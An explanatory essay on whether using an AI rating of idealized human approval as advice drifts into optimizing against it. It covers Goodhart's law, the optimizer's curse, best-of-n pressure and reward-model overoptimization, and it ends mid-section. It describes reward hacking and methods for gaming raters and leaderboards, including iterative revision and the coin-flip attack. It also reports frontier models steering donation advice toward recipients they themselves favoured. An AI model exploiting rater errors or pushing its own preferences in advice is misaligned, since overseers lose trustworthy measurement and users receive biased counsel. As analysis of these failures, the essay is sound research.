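# Does Using an AI Model of Human Values for Advice Turn into Optimizing Against It?

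## What is a value model, and how does advice differ from optimization?

A value model is an AI system that rates options, such as answers to a question, policies, medical treatments or places to donate, by how good they are or by how much people would approve of them on reflection. Today the natural candidate is a language model, either prompted for a verdict or fine-tuned to output a score. In advisory use, a person considers the rating along with other factors and then decides. In optimization, a search or training process is set up to raise the rating. A common view in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is that such a model is fairly safe to consult but unsafe to optimize, because a strong optimizer finds and exploits its errors. Whether advice remains distinct from optimization in practice is a harder question, related to the older debate over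 whether AI tools that only answer questions would eventually turn into agents.

### Why estimate idealized approval?

One proposal is that a value model should estimate idealized approval, meaning the approval people would give if they were better informed and had thought longer, instead of predicting what they say they want. One reason is that people want some bad things. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that expressed preferences can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating, and that popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just. It treats preferences as evidence about what matters, but not as the final standard. Another reason is that preferences change. People may later regret a choice that satisfies them now, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that they may end up glad of something that feels like a sacrifice at the time.

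Philosophers had the idea long before anyone could build it. Adam Smith described how people learn to judge their own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator", an imagined bystander who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter. In 1952 Roderick Firth used a similar figure to explain what moral statements mean. On his account, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, has no personal interest and no passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth accepted that any plausible account of such an observer "will be a partial description of God", a line quoted in Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*.

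Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software as a partial substitute. In their opening example, someone wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up, and so throws it in the wrong one. The advisor would gather the facts, apply the user's own moral criteria within some basic limits set by experts, and rank the options by how well they meet those criteria. The user may decline the advice. Giubilini and Savulescu expect some of it to look wrong and count this as a benefit, because a surprising verdict gives the user a reason to revise either the principle or the intuition until the two fit together (philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium). *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes the proposal as a shift in the field from machines that make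 moral decisions to machines that help people make them.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a more ambitious version, "coherent extrapolated volition", as the goal for a superintelligent machine. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, were wiser and had longer to deliberate, and would act on that. *Positive Alignment* (2026) shares the distrust of present wishes but doubts that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that the standard of correctness is still what people would want. If idealized humanity endorsed some kindly deception, a machine that followed it would deceive. Both objections are to the standard itself, so they would apply even to a value model that estimated idealized approval perfectly, which no real model does.

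Language models can now list most of the considerations that a moral philosopher would raise. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and compared these lists with ones by professional philosophers. On 100 dilemmas, three leading models captured between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' content. Much smaller models, with three to eight billion parameters, captured 81% to 86%, which suggests that listing considerations is the easier part of the task. When the leading models had to write an analysis, they scored around 70% against the same lists. A value model also has to weigh the considerations. Zhu and Lazar report work by sceptics in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

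Some of the errors are systematic. In research from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, five frontier models advised simulated users on donations, and all five leaned towards the recipients they themselves favoured, though nobody had instructed them to act on preferences. Post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant) may also push in a particular direction. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models before and after that stage on more than 10,000 human decisions. After post-training, the models were better at predicting people's moves in one-shot textbook games, where behaviour follows the theory, and much worse in long bargaining and persuasion games, where people retaliate and return favours. This result settles little about a model of *idealized* approval.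 Such a model is not supposed to reproduce ordinary behaviour, but a textbook solution is not what people would endorse on reflection either.

The proxy error is the difference between a value model's rating and the idealized approval it estimates. Nobody can observe this error directly, because nobody has ever reflected fully on anything. Firth's theory has the same problem, since, as Ben-Moshe notes, it is unclear what access people have to the reactions of such a perfect observer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) partly addresses this by having a language model guide users in reflecting on their values before it learns from their answers. Those answers are probably a better guide to idealized approval than a quick thumbs-up, but estimating it still requires extrapolating from them.

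### The same rating, used in two ways

Suppose a small charitable foundation can fund one proposal in each round. It asks a language model to rate every proposal from 0 to 1 by how much the trustees would approve of the grant after full reflection, meaning after they had read everything, talked to the people affected and argued it out.

If the trustees use the model as an advisor, they consider its rating of a proposal alongside the budget, the notes from a site visit and what they know about the applicant. They may reject a highly rated proposal because one of them remembers how the applicant spent its last grant. If they use the rating as a target, they set up a process that finds or writes the proposal with the highest rating, and they fund that proposal. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, sketches a machine that uses ratings as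 a target. It estimates the rating that a person would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest estimate. Idealizing the approval therefore doesn't make the estimate any less usable as a target. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) even defines an alignment target as a data structure that one can turn into an objective function.

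A value model has the same errors whether we use it for advice or optimize against it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier research on reward hacking, in which AI systems score well without doing what the score was meant to capture. The gap between proxy and goal comes from the evaluator, regardless of the optimizer's intent, and it widens as optimization gets stronger.

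*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of why optimization pressure matters, which also applies to the foundation. Suppose 49% of proposals are strong, 49% are middling and 2% are slick, and their approval after full reflection would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The rating gives 60% of its weight to this approval and 40% to an irrelevant quality that slick proposals have in abundance, so strong proposals are rated 0.62, middling ones 0.48 and slick ones 0.64.

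This rating is usually useful because it puts strong proposals above middling ones, and slick ones are rare. A foundation that funded a proposal at random would average 0.74 in true approval, and one that chose the better-rated of two would average 0.81. If it chose the top-rated of a hundred, the average would fall to 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that at least one of them is slick, and a slick proposal always gets the top rating. The model has the same error whether the foundation compares two proposals or a hundred, but the error does almost no harm when there are only two.

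*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. Yet for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on the status quo if the optimization pressure stays low enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The law guarantees only that some such proxy exists, so the one a foundation already has may not help. Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in *how human like do safe ai motivations need to be*, arguing that an AI system's motives can be good enough for many purposes without being motives that anyone would be happy to see "optimized extremely hard".

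Hard optimization of a flawed measure does not always make things worse, though. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a world with limited resources whose value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and a measure that covers only happiness. Maximizing the measure leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world began with three units of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain if it began with two of each, for a total of 4. The damage depends on how much of the unmeasured good there was to lose, so a rating is a greater risk for trustees who already choose well than for those who choose badly.

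### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2018), illustrates them with height as a measure of basketball ability.

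- Regressional: whoever selects on a noisy measure selects partly for the noise. Height does help, but a random seven-footer would probably not be as good as the best player, who is 6′3″.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range can fail far outside it. The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together, but pushing on one does not move the other. Practising basketball will not make anyone taller.
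- Adversarial: somebody with other aims learns what the measure is and games it. Aspiring players can lie about their height.

These differ a good deal in how much damage they do. In the regressional form, suppose a rating equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the share of a highly rated option's lead over the average that we should expect to be real is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half of the lead is real. A higher rating still means a better option on average, even at the extremes. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional form is therefore not really Goodhart's law; in any case, it cannot explain why things get worse.

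Gao and colleagues tested this by using a large reward model (a network that scores text for quality) in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model against the imitations. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept climbing. They attributed most of the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and optimization then produces answers so long that this is no longer true. They did not expect to see the adversarial form, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that their results might not hold for models that could, and that warning is still relevant.

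The size of the rare errors also matters. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme merits, further optimization goes from useless to harmful.

### Measuring the pressure

Optimization pressure is how far the ratings shift which options people choose or produce, compared with what would have happened without the ratings. It is measured in bits, where each bit is one halving of the possibilities. Singling out one of eight equally likely options takes three halvings (eight to four, four to two, two to one), so it is 3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* applies this to outcomes by counting how many are at least as good as the one achieved. If there are eight equally likely outcomes, achieving the best is 3 bits, and achieving the second best is 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

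Most uses of a rating are less clear-cut than picking a single winner, and shift the odds instead. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, extends the count to such cases. Write Q(x) for the chance that the foundation would fund proposal x without the ratings and P(x) for the chance that it funds x with them. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The formula takes the logarithm of the factor by which each proposal's chance has changed, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the proposal's new chance. Suppose the trustees would have been equally likely to fund any of eight proposals. If they now always fund the top-rated one, the formula gives 3 bits, as before. If the ratings raise the top proposal's chance from one in eight to one in two, and the other seven share the rest equally, it gives about 0.6 bits. If the trustees would have made the same choices without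 the ratings, it gives zero, even if they studied the ratings closely. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The measure is useful because it bounds how much the ratings can improve what gets chosen. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that in a model where the true quality of the options follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a shift of K nats can raise the average quality of what gets chosen by at most σ√(2K). Three bits can therefore raise the average by at most about two standard deviations, and zero bits cannot raise it at all. They also prove a second limit, which depends on how many human comparisons went into the reward model. Once the pressure exceeds roughly the logarithm of that number, adding more risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten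 times as much data raises this threshold by only about 3.3 bits.

Bits of KL divergence are a fair way to compare a little of one method with a lot of the same method, but only a rough guide for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher scores, used far more divergence than best-of-n (generating n options and keeping the top-rated one) for a similar effect. Changes unrelated to the rating count towards the total, while a tiny, well-aimed change can matter a great deal and barely add to it.

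### What would it mean for advice to collapse?

Over a few years, the foundation's use of the model for advice could turn into optimization by four routes, without the trustees ever voting to make the rating a target. The first is repeated queries: staff run a draft past the model before the trustees see it, reword the weak passages, run it again and keep whatever raised the score. In the second, another AI learns from the value model, as when a software firm trains a grant-writing system on the ratings and most applicants soon use it. The third is human deference. After a dozen rounds in which the top-rated proposal looked fine, the trustees stop arguing and approve it, so the advice becomes the decision. The fourth is selection across many deployments. If several hundred other foundations adopt the same language model, charities whose work it happens to overrate grow, hire and apply again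 while others close, which changes who is there to apply.

The claim that advice has collapsed into optimization has a weak sense and a strong one. The weak sense is that the ratings exert some pressure on choices, which is true of any advice worth having, since a rating that never changed a choice would measure zero bits and do no good. The strong sense is that the pressure grows until proxy errors dominate the outcome, so that proposals win because the model overrates them and further selection stops serving what the trustees would approve of on reflection. In the example of the slick proposals above, advice has collapsed only in the weak sense for the foundation that takes the better-rated of two, and its grants are better for it. For the foundation that searches through a hundred, advice has collapsed in the strong sense. A foundation could keep choosing between two proposals for decades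 without reaching that point, unless something in how it uses the ratings made the pressure grow.

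## How much optimization is there in picking the top-rated option?

The mildest way to let ratings decide something is to collect n proposals, have the value model rate each one once, and fund the top-rated one. Nobody rewrites a proposal after seeing its rating, and no other AI learns from the ratings. This is best-of-n, except that the proposals come from applicants instead of a text generator. It is optimization in the weak sense, since the ratings change which proposal wins. Whether it can also become optimization in the strong sense depends on n and on the errors the model makes at the very highest ratings.

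### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose the model has no bias, meaning that its errors average zero over many proposals of the same quality. The trustees should still expect the top-rated proposal to be worse than its rating, because the top rating is usually due partly to an error in that proposal's favor. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option expects 0.85 and gets zero. With thirty such options, the average shortfall would be about 2.

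The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported before correcting their figures in 2007. When the three options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, but its estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first published. At two standard deviations apart, it is the best one 92% of the time and its estimate is too high by 0.21 on average, so a result below the estimate is poor evidence that another option was better.

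A second example shows what happens as n grows. Let the true value of each proposal and the model's error follow independent standard normal distributions, and let the rating be their sum. Half of any lead in the ratings is then real, by the formula for regressional Goodhart in the previous section. With 10 proposals, the winner's expected rating is 2.18 and its expected true value is 1.09. With 100 they are 3.55 and 1.77, and with 1,000 they are 4.58 and 2.29. The overestimate and the expected true value both more than double between 10 proposals and 1,000, so trustees who took the ratings literally would be more disappointed even though they were choosing better proposals.

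Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it, by a larger fraction when the estimate is noisier. In the example, this halves every rating. Halving doesn't change the order of the proposals, so it corrects the trustees' expectations without changing which proposal they fund.

When some ratings are much noisier than others, the correction also changes the choice. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard error of $2, and five actions that each lose $20, whose estimates have a standard error of $100. About nine times in ten, the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions, and the highest estimate among those five is typically near $96. Someone who knew how noisy each estimate was, and that the ten actions lose $5 on average with a standard deviation of $15,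 would lower that $96 to a loss of about $3. They would barely change a good action's $10 estimate, so they would choose a good action.

Yudkowsky calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse". A powerful search for high ratings ends up selecting options whose ratings most exceed their true value, even if nobody intends this and the errors average zero. Arbital adds that the Bayesian remedy depends on its assumptions, and a wide enough search will also find cases where they are wrong. To apply this remedy, the foundation would need to know how noisy the model is on each kind of proposal, but it has no record of idealized approval from which to learn that.

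### The pressure in bits

To measure the pressure, compare the winner with a proposal drawn at random from everything that might have come in. Rank all possible proposals by rating, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top. The best of n sits below position u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ where a random proposal has density 1. Putting the two densities into the formula for KL divergence gives

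log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

| n | Winner's expected rating | Winner's expected true value | Pressure, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 nats (0.9 bits) |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.40 nats (2.0 bits) |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.84 nats (2.6 bits) |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 nats (5.2 bits) |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 nats (8.5 bits) |

For eight proposals the formula gives 1.7 bits, less than the 3 bits that the previous section counted for singling out one of eight. The figure is lower because the formula compares the chosen proposal with everything that might arrive, rather than only with the other seven. Always funding a proposal from the top eighth of that larger pool would take 3 bits, but the best of eight random arrivals falls outside the top eighth about a third of the time.

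Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true value when each option is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the n, but it can be far too high otherwise. If applicants only ever sent one of two stock proposals, in equal numbers, picking the better one could never exert more than 1 bit of pressure, however many proposals arrived. Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner is rated higher than a fresh random draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4.

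These amounts are modest. A foundation with a hundred applicants exerts at most about five bits (3.62 nats) of optimization pressure, and it would need around 3,750 applicants to double that. It also gets a reasonable improvement in quality for that much pressure. Under the limit in the previous section, 3.62 nats can raise average quality by at most 2.7 standard deviations. With a hundred proposals, choosing by a perfect rating would raise it by 2.5, and choosing by the rating that is half noise raises it by 1.77.

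### When a higher rating means a worse option

In the normal example, having more options always helps. The evidence that it can also hurt originally came from Gao and colleagues. They found that the true score in best-of-n follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. They chose the formula using n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

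Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when extra candidates start to hurt. They write Q(u) for the average true value of the options at position u in the ranking. Since the winner lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, its expected true value is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

With n = 1, this is the plain average of Q. As n grows, the weight shifts towards the highest ratings, and at n = 64 nearly half of it is on the top 1%. The formula uses only the order of the ratings, so rescaling them without changing that order has no effect. Adding candidates can lower V only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-rated options are worse on average than lower-rated ones.

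The slick proposals of the previous section are a case where Q does fall. It is 0.6 over the bottom 49% of ratings, 0.9 over the next 49% and 0.4 over the top 2%, and the integral works out as

V(n) = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

The value of the average grant peaks at 0.84, when the foundation chooses among four proposals. With nineteen or more, the trustees would do better to pick one at random.

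Whether Q falls near the top depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of all proposals are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. A rating of 10 requires an error of 9 if the proposal is good and an error of 10 if it is bad. If errors of 10 are much rarer than errors of 9, a proposal rated 10 is almost certainly good. If they are about equally common, it is about as likely to be bad as good. The table gives the chance that a proposal with a given rating is good, under four assumptions about the errors.

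| Errors | Rating of 3 | Rating of 10 | Rating of 50 | True value of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | approaches the best possible |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 75% | 60% | 52% | returns to the average |
| Normal, but twice as large for bad proposals | 45% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | ends below random choice |

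With normal errors, each extra unit of error is rarer than the last by a growing factor, so merit becomes the only credible explanation of an extreme rating. With Laplace errors, that factor is constant, so past a certain point a higher rating adds no information and the winner's expected value levels off. Heavy-tailed errors are occasionally enormous, and an error of 50 is barely rarer than one of 49. The highest ratings then go to the proposals with the largest errors, which are no better than average. Gui and colleagues prove all three results for any bounded range of true values, provided that the error does not depend on the true value. They also show that mixing in a small amount of heavy-tailed error eventually brings the winner back to the average.

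The last row, the most worrying of the four, drops that proviso. When errors are normal but their spread depends on the true value, the winner's value converges on whichever level of quality has the largest errors. If the model is least reliable about the worst options, a big enough search selects them. This happens with Arbital's ten actions, where choosing at random loses $5 on average and choosing the highest estimate loses about $17. A value model could easily have this flaw, because sound proposals resemble one another and what the model has seen before, while proposals can be bad in many strange ways.

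*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) contains a precursor to the theorem about heavy tails. It considers accepting only options rated above a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error is light-tailed and true value has no ceiling, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

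Kwa and colleagues also showed that limiting optimization to a few bits doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. A process that produces an option with a very high rating t in a fraction c/t of cases raises the average rating by about c. As t grows, the KL divergence this takes shrinks towards zero, and true value hardly changes. In the two reward models they examined, the ratings appeared to be light-tailed, and a search for adversarial inputs found none rated highly enough to exploit in this way. They took this as a sign that the errors were light-tailed too, but doubted that the errors were independent of true value.

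Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure in training. The foundation's ratings are bounded between 0 and 1, but that doesn't prevent the failure when the foundation picks the top-rated proposal. Squeezing a heavy-tailed score into that range preserves the order of the proposals, so the same one wins.

### Why small tests miss the problem

A defect in the top fraction δ of ratings has little effect until n is about 1/δ. The chance that at least one of n proposals falls in that fraction is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most nδ. Gui and colleagues prove that the defect can change V(n) by at most this chance times the full range of true values. For the slick proposals, 1/δ is 50. A foundation meets a slick proposal in 8% of rounds when choosing among four proposals and in 64% when choosing among fifty. The peak comes as early as four only because four proposals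 already capture most of the possible gain, so even a small risk outweighs the remaining gain.

Suppose only one proposal in ten thousand is slick. A foundation that chooses among a hundred proposals would fund a slick one about once in a hundred rounds. Its record would look excellent, and so would any measure of the model's average accuracy. A company that used the same model to choose among ten thousand machine-written drafts would pick a slick one 63% of the time. Testing at small n cannot rule this out, because however steadily V rises up to the largest n tested, another possible curve matches it almost exactly up to that point and later falls back to the average.

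Simulations by Gui and colleagues, with n up to 512, show the same thing. Normally distributed errors never produced a downturn, while errors with very heavy tails produced one at every level of correlation between rating and true value. With much milder heavy tails (a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), the curve was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually turn down. Average accuracy gave little warning of failure. In one of the cases where bad options had the largest errors, the rating ranked 83% of pairs of options correctly, and best-of-n still failed.

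### How often it happens

The failure is uncommon with real candidates. Gui and colleagues used 13 reward models to choose among answers from a public collection, which has 32 answers to each question and records whether each answer is correct. The questions covered five tasks (mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short programs), giving 65 combinations of model and task. In 59 of them, the top-rated eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming.

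Four of the six reward models clearly reduced correctness. One did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. The other three reduced correctness from the second candidate onwards, and their losses by n = 32 ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these three has 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem. The results don't establish why code is different. One possible explanation is that a program can look right line by line and still fail when it runs, but the failures also depended on which language model had written the programs.

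A separate failure appeared in mathematics when the researchers changed what the reward model could see. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 problems. None of the four reward models showed a reliable downturn when they saw both the question and the answer. When one of them saw only the answers, its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 it had lost 6 points of correctness from its peak. When the researchers kept the usual format but masked the question, the drop was only 0.8 points, within the noise. The unfamiliar layout, and not just the missing question, therefore seems to account for a good part of the failure. For the foundation, the practical worry is a proposal in a form the model rarely encounters.

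Gui and colleagues also tested capping n as a remedy. For each combination, they used half of the questions to check whether the top eighth did worse than average and, if it did, to choose a cap. They then measured the effect on the other half. Compared with always choosing among 32, the cap raised correctness by 9.2 points in the six bad cases and by 0.85 points over all 65. A softened rule, which favours high ratings without always taking the highest, did about as well. The check on the top eighth scored 0.98 at predicting where a cap would help (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97, so in practice it would have been enough to detect nearly all of these failures, although in theory it can miss them.

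The normal model also fits experimental results fairly well. Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a much larger reward model as the stand-in for the truth and up to 8,192 candidates per question. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best result each could achieve at any n. More comparisons kept raising that peak, but by less and less. It rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as expected when picking among normally distributed options using noisy comparisons.

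A foundation today would probably prompt a general-purpose language model for its ratings instead of training a reward model, and with such judges the more common problem is that the ratings don't help much. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 user questions. The scores had a respectable correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the top-scored answer captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. Much of the correlation came from some questions tending to get better answers than others, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question. The model also used only about twenty different scores, so two thirds of comparisons between similar answers ended in a tie. The choice between tied answers is random, so the actual optimization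 pressure is then below the bound in the table. When Landesberg asked the model to compare two answers directly, the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21% to 61%.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives some evidence of the optimizer's curse in such judges. Language models chose the best of 16 programs, and tests showed which programs worked. Two small Qwen judges accepted far more of the winning programs than passed the tests. Judges from two other model families went from rejecting too many to accepting too many after a one-word change in their instructions. Writing their own solution first made judges more accurate when they could solve the problem and less accurate when they couldn't.

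### Correct answers and approved ones

The best of this evidence comes from tasks with an answer key. Math problems have known solutions and programs can be run to see whether they work, so researchers can plot the true value of the top-rated answers and see whether it falls. Nobody can do this for idealized approval, and studies of open-ended tasks have to use a substitute for the true value. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that letting a judge choose among several answers improved the responses to medical and scientific questions, but the grader was another language model with a list of criteria. If the judge and the grader share a blind spot, it distorts the measured improvement.

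Gao and colleagues acknowledged a version of this limit. Their experiments measured the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people actually want. The second gap arises partly because labellers may prefer whatever merely looks right. For a value model, it also includes any difference between a quick judgement and a fully considered one.

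The trustees could use a substitute, such as their own opinion of each grant two years later. This would reveal mistakes that become clear with experience, but not those the trustees share with the model. It would also be slow. With a hundred applicants a round, the top 1% of ratings is a single proposal, so thirty rounds would yield thirty cases for judging the part of the ranking that determines which proposal is picked.

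Having a small number of proposals also gives the foundation some protection, because it will seldom encounter a defect much rarer than one in n. This holds only if the ratings don't influence the proposals. Once people revise their proposals after seeing the ratings, a defect that used to appear in one in ten thousand may become more common.

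## What changes when the model is asked again and again?

People use "repeated querying" to mean three different things. A foundation may have the model rate more proposals before making a single grant, which is best-of-n with a larger n. It may consult the model about many unrelated grants. Or an applicant may get a rating for a draft, revise it and submit it again. The third practice is adaptive querying, where earlier ratings determine what the asker submits next. Only adaptive querying lets the asker learn where the model is wrong.

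Consulting the model about more unrelated grants leads to more mistakes in total, but it doesn't make a mistake more likely in any one round. If 2% of proposals are slick, as in the earlier example, a foundation that chooses among four at a time will make about eight bad grants in a hundred rounds.

An applicant who revises can find a slick draft with far fewer ratings, because they can use each rating to choose the next change. Suppose a draft is slick only if it has the right combination of fourteen stylistic features, each present or absent, so that one draft in 16,384 qualifies. Suppose also that each correct feature raises the rating a little. An applicant who wrote drafts at random would need about 16,000 ratings, on average, to find the combination. An applicant who changes one feature at a time and keeps whatever raises the rating needs fifteen. Those fifteen ratings produce 14 bits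 of optimization pressure, whereas picking the best of fifteen unrevised drafts produces at most 2.6. Revising is this efficient only because the rating rises gradually. If the rating rose only when all fourteen features were right, revising would be no better than guessing.

### How to climb a leaderboard without learning anything

The theory of adaptive querying comes from a simpler case, in which the thing being queried is a test set with known answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues pointed out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that statistical theory assumes analysts choose their hypotheses before they see the data. In practice, analysts reuse the same data and choose new hypotheses based on earlier results. The study of how this affects their conclusions is now called adaptive data analysis.

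A machine learning competition is the standard example. Contestants predict the hidden labels of m test examples, and the organizer posts the share that each submission gets right. This score estimates how accurate the submission would be on all examples of that kind, with some error because m examples are only a sample.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compare two cases. If contestants fix all k submissions in advance, the chance that any posted score is off by more than ε is at most

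2k · exp(−2ε²m).

The exponential shrinks so quickly that a larger k makes little difference, and the largest likely error grows roughly as √(log k / m). This argument fails once a submission can depend on earlier scores, because it is then no longer independent of the test set. The error can then grow as fast as √(k/m). With m = 10,000 examples and k = 1,000 submissions, the two formulas give about 0.03 and 0.32. Both leave out constant factors, so they are better for comparing the two cases than for predicting an actual error.

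Blum and Hardt show how a contestant could exploit this without building a classifier at all. With 10,000 examples that each have one of two labels, the attack goes as follows:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of coin flips, each guessing all 10,000 labels. Nearly all of them score between 49% and 51%.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%, which will be about 500 of them. By luck, they match the hidden labels 50.4% of the time on average.
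3. For each example, take a majority vote of the lists that remain.
4. Submit the result. It scores about 57%.

Each surviving list matches the hidden labels slightly more than half the time. The lists are otherwise unrelated, so voting cancels much of the randomness and combines their small advantages. The best single list would have scored only about 51.6%. On new examples the combined list is still right half the time, because it doesn't depend on what the examples contain. Only the last of the 1,001 submissions depended on earlier scores, so one adaptive step was enough.

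When Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 4,000 labels, the posted score climbed while accuracy on a separate set of 8,000 stayed at chance. Their remedy is the Ladder, which posts a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Random guesses seldom beat the previous best by that much, so the contestant learns very little from them. The error grows at most as the cube root of log k / m, or about 0.09 in the example. On 1,785 real submissions to a photography competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

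*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that still causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives a randomized version with a better guarantee.

### What carries over to a value model

A value model's errors are more stable than a test set's, which depend on which examples happened to be in the sample. The model may, for instance, give too much weight to letters of community support. Collecting more proposals doesn't shrink that error, and asking about the same proposal again mostly repeats it.

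This makes the value model's errors more useful to someone who finds them. The coin-flip contestant's advantage disappears on new examples, but an applicant who discovers that support letters raise ratings can include one in the next proposal, and so can other applicants. It also makes the problem harder to detect. A new test set immediately exposes leaderboard overfitting, but the same model would overrate new proposals with support letters too. The Ladder wouldn't help much either, because its margin screens out only small, lucky gains, and a support letter that reliably adds 0.1 to a rating would clear it.

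The formula √(k/m) doesn't apply to a value model, which has no m. How many queries an applicant needs depends on how easy the model's errors are to find. An applicant might guess the trick with support letters on the first try, but might never find an error that requires fourteen features at once.

The idea of counting how much information the ratings reveal does carry over. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, analyses loops in which a language model proposes a change and learns only whether it beat the previous version, which is one bit per round. Gallego proves that this is enough for inflation to grow with the square root of the number of rounds, if the proposer can write solutions that behave differently on different test cases. A foundation that told applicants only "better" or "worse" would therefore slow their learning without stopping it, and the applicant with fourteen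 features to adjust would need no more feedback than that.

### Why leaderboards have mostly held up

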